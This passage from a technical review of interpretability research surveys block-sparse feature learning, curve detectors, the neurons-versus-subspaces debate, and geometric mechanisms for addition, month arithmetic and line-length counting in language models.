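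After training an SAE of the same size, they also combined its latents into candidate manifolds using statistics of when and how strongly the latents activated. The table gives the average R² for recovering a feature, first when the features occur independently and then when some tend to occur together.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
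| SAE, regrouped using PCA of latent values | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, regrouped using partial correlations | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping closes most of the gap if the features are independent, but works less well if they are correlated. Since concepts in real text and images are correlated, this is a strong argument for learning the groups during training. The score of 0.77 is well below the scores of 0.93 and above that Fel and colleagues obtained on similar data, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

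Across ten training runs on the independent data, a feature needed either one or two blocks, or could not be recovered even with eight. A single block captured each feature in at least one run, so none was impossible to capture. Features still split across blocks when the number of blocks was reduced to exactly 128, one per feature. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse, and with eight active, every feature split. This sensitivity is a practical problem for real models, where the right number is unknown.

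When a feature splits across two blocks, the blocks usually end up covering different, nearly orthogonal dimensions of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the feature at about the same time and became somewhat alike, then moved apart. They tentatively suggest that each block learns only from the inputs on which it is active, so training reinforces whatever it captures that the other misses.

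Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, makes overlapping blocks compete:

1. Let the blocks specialise for about 16 passes through the data.
2. For each input, go through the blocks from the longest to the shortest and accept them one by one.
3. If a block overlaps an accepted block by more than 0.1, skip it and record a win for the accepted block.
4. If two blocks ever overlap by more than 0.5, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever they compete.
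5. Stop when the required number of blocks is active.

The low threshold catches many pairs of blocks that would later have represented different features, so decisions at that level are reversible. Competition makes two blocks that share a feature take turns reconstructing all of it, so they become more alike until they pass the higher threshold. On the correlated data, the share of features recovered well rose from 77% to 90%. SASA's nuclear norm might also reduce splitting, but these experiments did not include it.

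Blocks of a fixed width also merge features. With a width of 3, a single block sometimes represented up to three unrelated straight-line features, which brings back the problem of units with several meanings. Mixing widths could solve this, and the best assignment of features to mixed-width blocks would have a lower loss, but training did not reach that assignment with any of the four selection rules that Jerpelea and Ananthram tried. Choosing the blocks with the longest vectors favoured wide blocks, because more coordinates make a longer vector, and correcting for width favoured narrow ones too much. Once a feature had settled in a block of the wrong width, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

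Splitting also appeared in real image models. Blocks trained on DINOv3 and on CLIP, which matches images with captions, affected the concepts they represented, but for most concepts Jerpelea and Ananthram saw the effect only when they removed several blocks together.

Labels can help train the blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) trains vanilla blocks on DINOv3 using outlines of the objects in each picture. Each object category gets a block that starts from the directions in which patches of that object are strongest. Extra loss terms reward a chosen block for reconstructing the difference between the object and its background, and for being active on the object. In a test with 75 blocks, AI reviewers judged whether the patches that most activated a block shared a specific meaning. The coherence score was 93.4%, compared with 67.9% for blocks trained with the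 same object losses but without the special starting directions or the adaptive weighting of the losses.

Some of the benefit extended to categories that had no outlines during training. For these, the best single block detected the object in 66.1% of the pictures that contained it, against 59.2% for the comparison blocks, with false alarms on about 5% of the pictures that did not. But the method gives up some of the advantage of working without labels.

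### Curve detectors as one block or many neurons

Fel and colleagues also re-examined one of the best-known findings about individual neurons. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) had studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular orientations. Curves were a good test of whether neurons have clear meanings, because artificial curves are easy to draw and only a few layers separate these neurons from the image. Each neuron covers a limited range of orientations, with some gaps between the ranges. SAE latents fill most of the gaps, but each still covers a narrow range.

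A single Grassmannian block of width 16 was active at every orientation. As the orientation θ of a drawn curve goes from 0° to 360°, the block's contribution traces a closed loop, which we can write as a sum of harmonics:

m(θ) = c + Σ (u cos ωθ + v sin ωθ), summed over ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Each harmonic ω has its own vectors u and v, and circles their plane ω times as the curve turns through 360°. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, 89% in total. The first distinguishes all orientations. The second is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, which would explain why some curve neurons respond to both. The third repeats every 120°.

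Any closed loop can be described in harmonics, so the team checked that the higher ones weren't noise. They replaced everything except the first harmonic with random noise of the same size and passed the result through the block. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance.

This control rules out noise, but separate curve detectors would produce similar harmonics. Suppose a layer has many neurons with equally narrow responses, centered at evenly spaced angles around the circle. The similarity between the layer's responses to two curves then depends only on the angle between the curves, so the principal components are sines and cosines, as with the four seasons. Narrower responses put more variance into higher harmonics. The block is a compact summary of the family of neurons, but the loop does not show that the network treats orientation as one variable.

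Cammarata, who worked on both the original curve detectors and the block-sparse paper, argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. Cammarata contends that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 seemed to combine unrelated things, which Cammarata now attributes to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, with each neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately, an estimated 90% or so had one main function.

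If that is right, training a second model to find better units may be unnecessary. Several studies in November 2026 tested parts of the argument. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero and found that the loss rose by only 2.9%. Another model, given a short description of a neuron, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

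Even if neurons are legible, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Researchers would want a way to group that many neurons, even if each had a perfect label.

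The two approaches also often concern different parts of a network. SASA works on the residual stream, while the audits of language models cover MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. Subspaces could therefore be good units for the residual stream, and neurons for the MLP layers.

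That would not settle the case of the curve detectors, since the block there describes a layer of neurons directly, and both the block and each neuron have a clear meaning. The weights into the next layer could help decide which description is closer to what the network computes. If later neurons respond to particular orientations, their weights should be concentrated on a few neighbouring detectors, whereas if they use a harmonic, the weights should rise and fall smoothly around the whole circle.

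## Computations explained through geometry

The shape of a representation affects a network's output only if later weights use it. The best way to check whether they do is to follow a computation from input to output, which researchers have done for a few tasks that involve adding or counting.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They found that the model places each number on circles and adds by rotation, much like adding hours on a clock. The hour hand is at 240° at 8 o'clock, and adding seven hours turns it another 210°. The total is 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, so the hand points to 3 o'clock.

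The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, so it can't simply add the angles. It needs two trigonometric identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For the clock sum, these give

cos 450° = (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0

sin 450° = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the correct angle for 3 o'clock. The output weights then give each possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for 3 o'clock and 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock.

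With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the second-best answer would score 0.998, close to the right answer's score of 1. The network separates the answers more clearly by using five circles, which the numbers from 0 to 113 go around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If the five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the numbers on either side of it total about −2.

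The five circles take up ten directions in the network's hidden layer. These directions show where the information is, and the trigonometric identities also predict how the inputs combine. For example, cos a cos b and sin a sin b should have equal and opposite weights, and Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 and −43.6 on the first circle. Scores of the form cos(a + b − c) explained 95% of the variance in the network's output. Keeping only the five circles in the output lowered the loss by 70%, so most of what was removed was noise.

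The network memorised its training examples early but began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking. Its performance with the five circles alone showed that the method was forming thousands of passes before the jump.

This is close to a complete explanation of one small network, though 79 of its 512 neurons don't fit the formula well. The explanation doesn't apply to every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the circles emerge from random initial weights through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some frequencies start with an advantage.

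### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, where most sums are not modular. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It approximates the activation for a number *a* as a weighted sum of nine functions: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first function places numbers along a line and the others place them on circles, which together form a generalised helix. The circle for *T* = 10 gives the last digit, and *T* = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

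To test the fit, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's point for the right number. The table shows how much the replacement raised the logit of the right answer at each method's best layer.

| Replacement | *a* + *b* | *a* − 23 | *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | *a* × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
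| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation and did better than nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result depends on the shape and not only on the number of dimensions. Principal components did better for division and multiplication, which suggests that those tasks use further structure in the activations.

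Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by a "clock" procedure:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as points on helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both points to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into the point for *a* + *b*.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 turn that point into scores for possible answers.

In support of step 3, the nine-function helix for *a* + *b* reproduced the last token's activation better than 27 principal components at some layers. GPT-J could also answer 80% of the prompts with only 1% of its neurons. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with values from a helix formula preserved about 75% of the performance.

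They could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines that step 3 seems to require. The clock procedure also fits Llama less well than the other models. One reason they suggest is Llama's gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two separate measurements of the activation.

### Months as ordinary numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Although language models represent months on a circle, Llama does not find the answer by going halfway around it.

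They first used distributed alignment search to locate the calculation. Just before the MLP at layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add at the last token, with an interchange intervention accuracy above 95%. Just after the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer began to work. The same change occurred at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, which suggested a shared mechanism.

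The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Rotation around the months | Ordinary addition, then conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the layer 18 state from a month question into a sum | Totals of 9 and 21 look the same, since both mean September | The model outputs the total | Different numbers for 9 and 21 |
| Copying the state from "6+8=" into a month question | No particular month | February | The predicted month about as often as the model normally answers correctly |
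| Passing December | No harder | An extra step, so more errors | 100% correct for totals up to 12, 68% for 13 to 24, 31% for 25 to 36 |
| Circle of answers at the last token | Present at layer 18 | May appear later | Reliably found only from layers 22 to 25 |

The last test is the weakest, because Feucht and colleagues searched for the circle only within the top five principal components. The first is the most convincing. It produced the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even for month questions that Llama answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied state gave the right total 63% of the time. Many of Llama's errors therefore come from converting the total into a month.

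The addition itself still uses circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, not 12. For August plus six, or 8 + 6, the period-5 circle adds the remainders 3 and 1 to get 4. The period-10 circle adds 8 and 6, which leaves a remainder of 4. The remainders from the six circles together identify 14. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a reproduction on a personal website, also recovered these six periods with linear probes.

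Feucht and colleagues traced much of this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP at layer 18. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Removing only the two neurons for odd and even totals made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer of the wrong parity.

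These neurons may also perform the multiplication missing from the account of GPT-J. In one neuron, the first measurement responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of added hours is one more than a multiple of 5. Multiplying the two combines information about both inputs. On calendar and clock questions, the two measurements respond to different inputs in about 17 of the 28 neurons. None of the neurons show this pattern on ordinary sums, so it is less clear how they combine the inputs there.

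This changes how we should interpret the circles of weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues' interventions are still good evidence that the circle at the day's own token identifies the day. But the addition happens at a different token and on different circles, so the weekday circle seems to store an input to the calculation rather than carry it out. This also fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that the weekdays behave like seven separate states.

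The results may also explain why Mueller and colleagues' benchmark found no good evidence of a carried 1. For 17 + 25, the period-10 circle gives a last digit of 2 and the period-100 circle gives approximately 42, without a carry. But *The Shape of Addition* finds carries in sums of several numbers. It describes a carry that varies continuously and causes errors when noise pushes it across a threshold.

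Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary for general readers, takes the steering results as proof that the model computes with these circles. The team steered answers about months, weekdays and hours using directions learned from ordinary sums, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire acknowledges in a footnote that this leaves its account incomplete. The copying experiments are better evidence because they use states the model itself produces. It is still unclear how Llama converts 14 to February, whether other models use the same method, and how they handle questions that count backwards.

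### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will end, a language model has to track the line's length in characters, but it receives only tokens, without their character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

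In their main example, earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters and the current line has 42. With its leading space, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and fit, while "aluminum" would bring it to 51. If "aluminum" comes next, the model should start a new line first. It does this in four stages:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers add up token lengths to estimate how many characters the line has so far.
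2. At each line break, the model records the length of the line that has just ended.
3. Other attention heads compare the current count with the earlier line length to estimate how many characters remain.
4. Late layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

The team averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of its variance. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the averages lie on a curve, so someone who used only that probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along one direction. Spacing the counts evenly along a line, with enough distance to distinguish neighbours, would make the vector for 150 extremely long. Giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions. The curve lies mostly in six dimensions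 and keeps the vectors at similar lengths.

Each attention head in the first layer writes along a nearly straight line, and this curve appears only when their outputs are added. For example, for about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends only to the last line break, and its output indicates a count of roughly 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the line break, its output indicates about 40, adjusted if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Other heads switch at different distances from the line break. Five heads in the first layer estimate the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

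### Rotating one count against another

An attention head computes how strongly to attend to an earlier token by multiplying the current activation by one matrix and the earlier activation by another, then taking the dot product of the results. In the residual stream, the directions for a character count and an equal line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The counts and widths each lie along a curve, and the matrices of a "boundary head" align the two curves almost perfectly but with a shift, so a count of 45 might match a width of 50. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width.

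A simplified version shows why this requires more than one dimension. Suppose the 150 counts are spread evenly around a circle, 2.4° apart, and the head shifts them by five. The table gives the dot products for a width of 50. The last column averages the dot products from this circle and a second one that turns three times as fast.

| Current count | One circle | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
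| 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Both versions peak at 45, but the second circle makes the peak much sharper. If the count and the width were each a single number along a direction, the score would depend on their product and keep rising as the line grew, with no peak near the limit.

The output of a single boundary head is nearly one-dimensional and can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted from this geometry that the model would need others with different shifts, and they found them. The sum of the heads' outputs forms a two-dimensional curve that separates the character counts evenly.

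By about 90% of the way through the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary drawn from the average activations predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

### Interventions and an illusion

Removing the subspace for the count made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly affected them otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, the team also replaced the count with averages for other counts. Altering only the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model started a new line.

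As with steering along fitted curves, the replacement experiment shows that the subspace matters, but it would probably work whatever the shape of the curve. The boundary heads are better evidence that the shape matters, because their weights align the two curves. A randomly chosen head in the same layer barely aligns them.

The team also used the mechanism to design an "illusion". The characters "@@" mark positions in files that list changes to code, and some counting heads attend to them as they do to line breaks. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example disrupted the line-break prediction, although the line length stayed the same. Of 180 two-character sequences, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. Those with large effects mostly came from code, and many of them also drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break.

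### Two descriptions of the same count

The team also described the count with a sparse dictionary of 10 million features, trained across layers. Ten of its features track the count, each active over its own range. At a count of 42, for example, two are active, one covering about 35 to 55 and the other about 45 to 65. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near their decoder directions.

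In Bhalla and colleagues' terms, this is closer to shattering than to compact capture. However, dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into similar ranges, whereas an SAE can divide a circle in many equally good ways. The team suggests that the start of the line anchors the features. Larger dictionaries did not keep cutting the curve into narrower pieces, which Michaud and colleagues had feared might happen, though some features did split by line width.

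The features were essential for finding the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without them and made little progress. They had not separated the current count from the line width, had not expected the width to appear only at line breaks, and had looked for the count along a single direction. The features showed which quantities the model tracks and where it tracks them. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the team tested them on text wrapped at known widths.

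The curve made the comparison easier to understand because a boundary head could be described as one shift that works for every width, instead of a table of interactions between features for the count and features for the width. The curve also explains why several heads are necessary. The team calls the extra effort of understanding many fragments a "complexity tax". But fitting a curve took researchers a lot of time and required knowing what to measure. The team relied on features alone for the parts of the model that determine the next word.

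The study gives no overall figure for how much of the line-breaking behaviour it explains. It doesn't establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines, or what the model does when several next words of different lengths are plausible.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in public models. Linear probes recovered the count with an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. Model size did not explain how well the models predicted line breaks. Pythia 410M got 64% of them right, while GPT-2 XL, which is several times larger, got 20%. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more.

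The reproduction supports the claim that many models track the count, but not the rest of the mechanism. It included no interventions, and every text had a width of 150, so it could not test how models compare the count with different widths. Its PCA plots show curves, but PCA plots are weak evidence by themselves.

### Beyond ordered quantities

Numbers, dates and line lengths suit geometric explanations because adding or comparing them amounts to a shift along a scale. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* shows mathematically that a single matrix can shift every point along a curve built from sines and cosines, but not along most equally curved shapes. Many other concepts have no obvious operation of this kind.

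Geometric explanations can also apply to computations on items that have no natural order. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis of modular addition to other mathematical groups, including the ways of rearranging a list. According to the paper, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and combines two rearrangements by multiplying their matrices. Rotation is a special case of this method. The networks were again small and trained on a single task.

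Outside ordered quantities, most of the evidence from language models and other large networks concerns representations rather than computations. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) includes a surface of colours and an evolutionary tree in a model of genomes, but presents both as structures in the activations, not as steps in a computation. McCoy and colleagues' 2026 intervention on roles and fillers goes further by showing that later layers respond to a word's role, but it doesn't show how the weights of those layers use the role.
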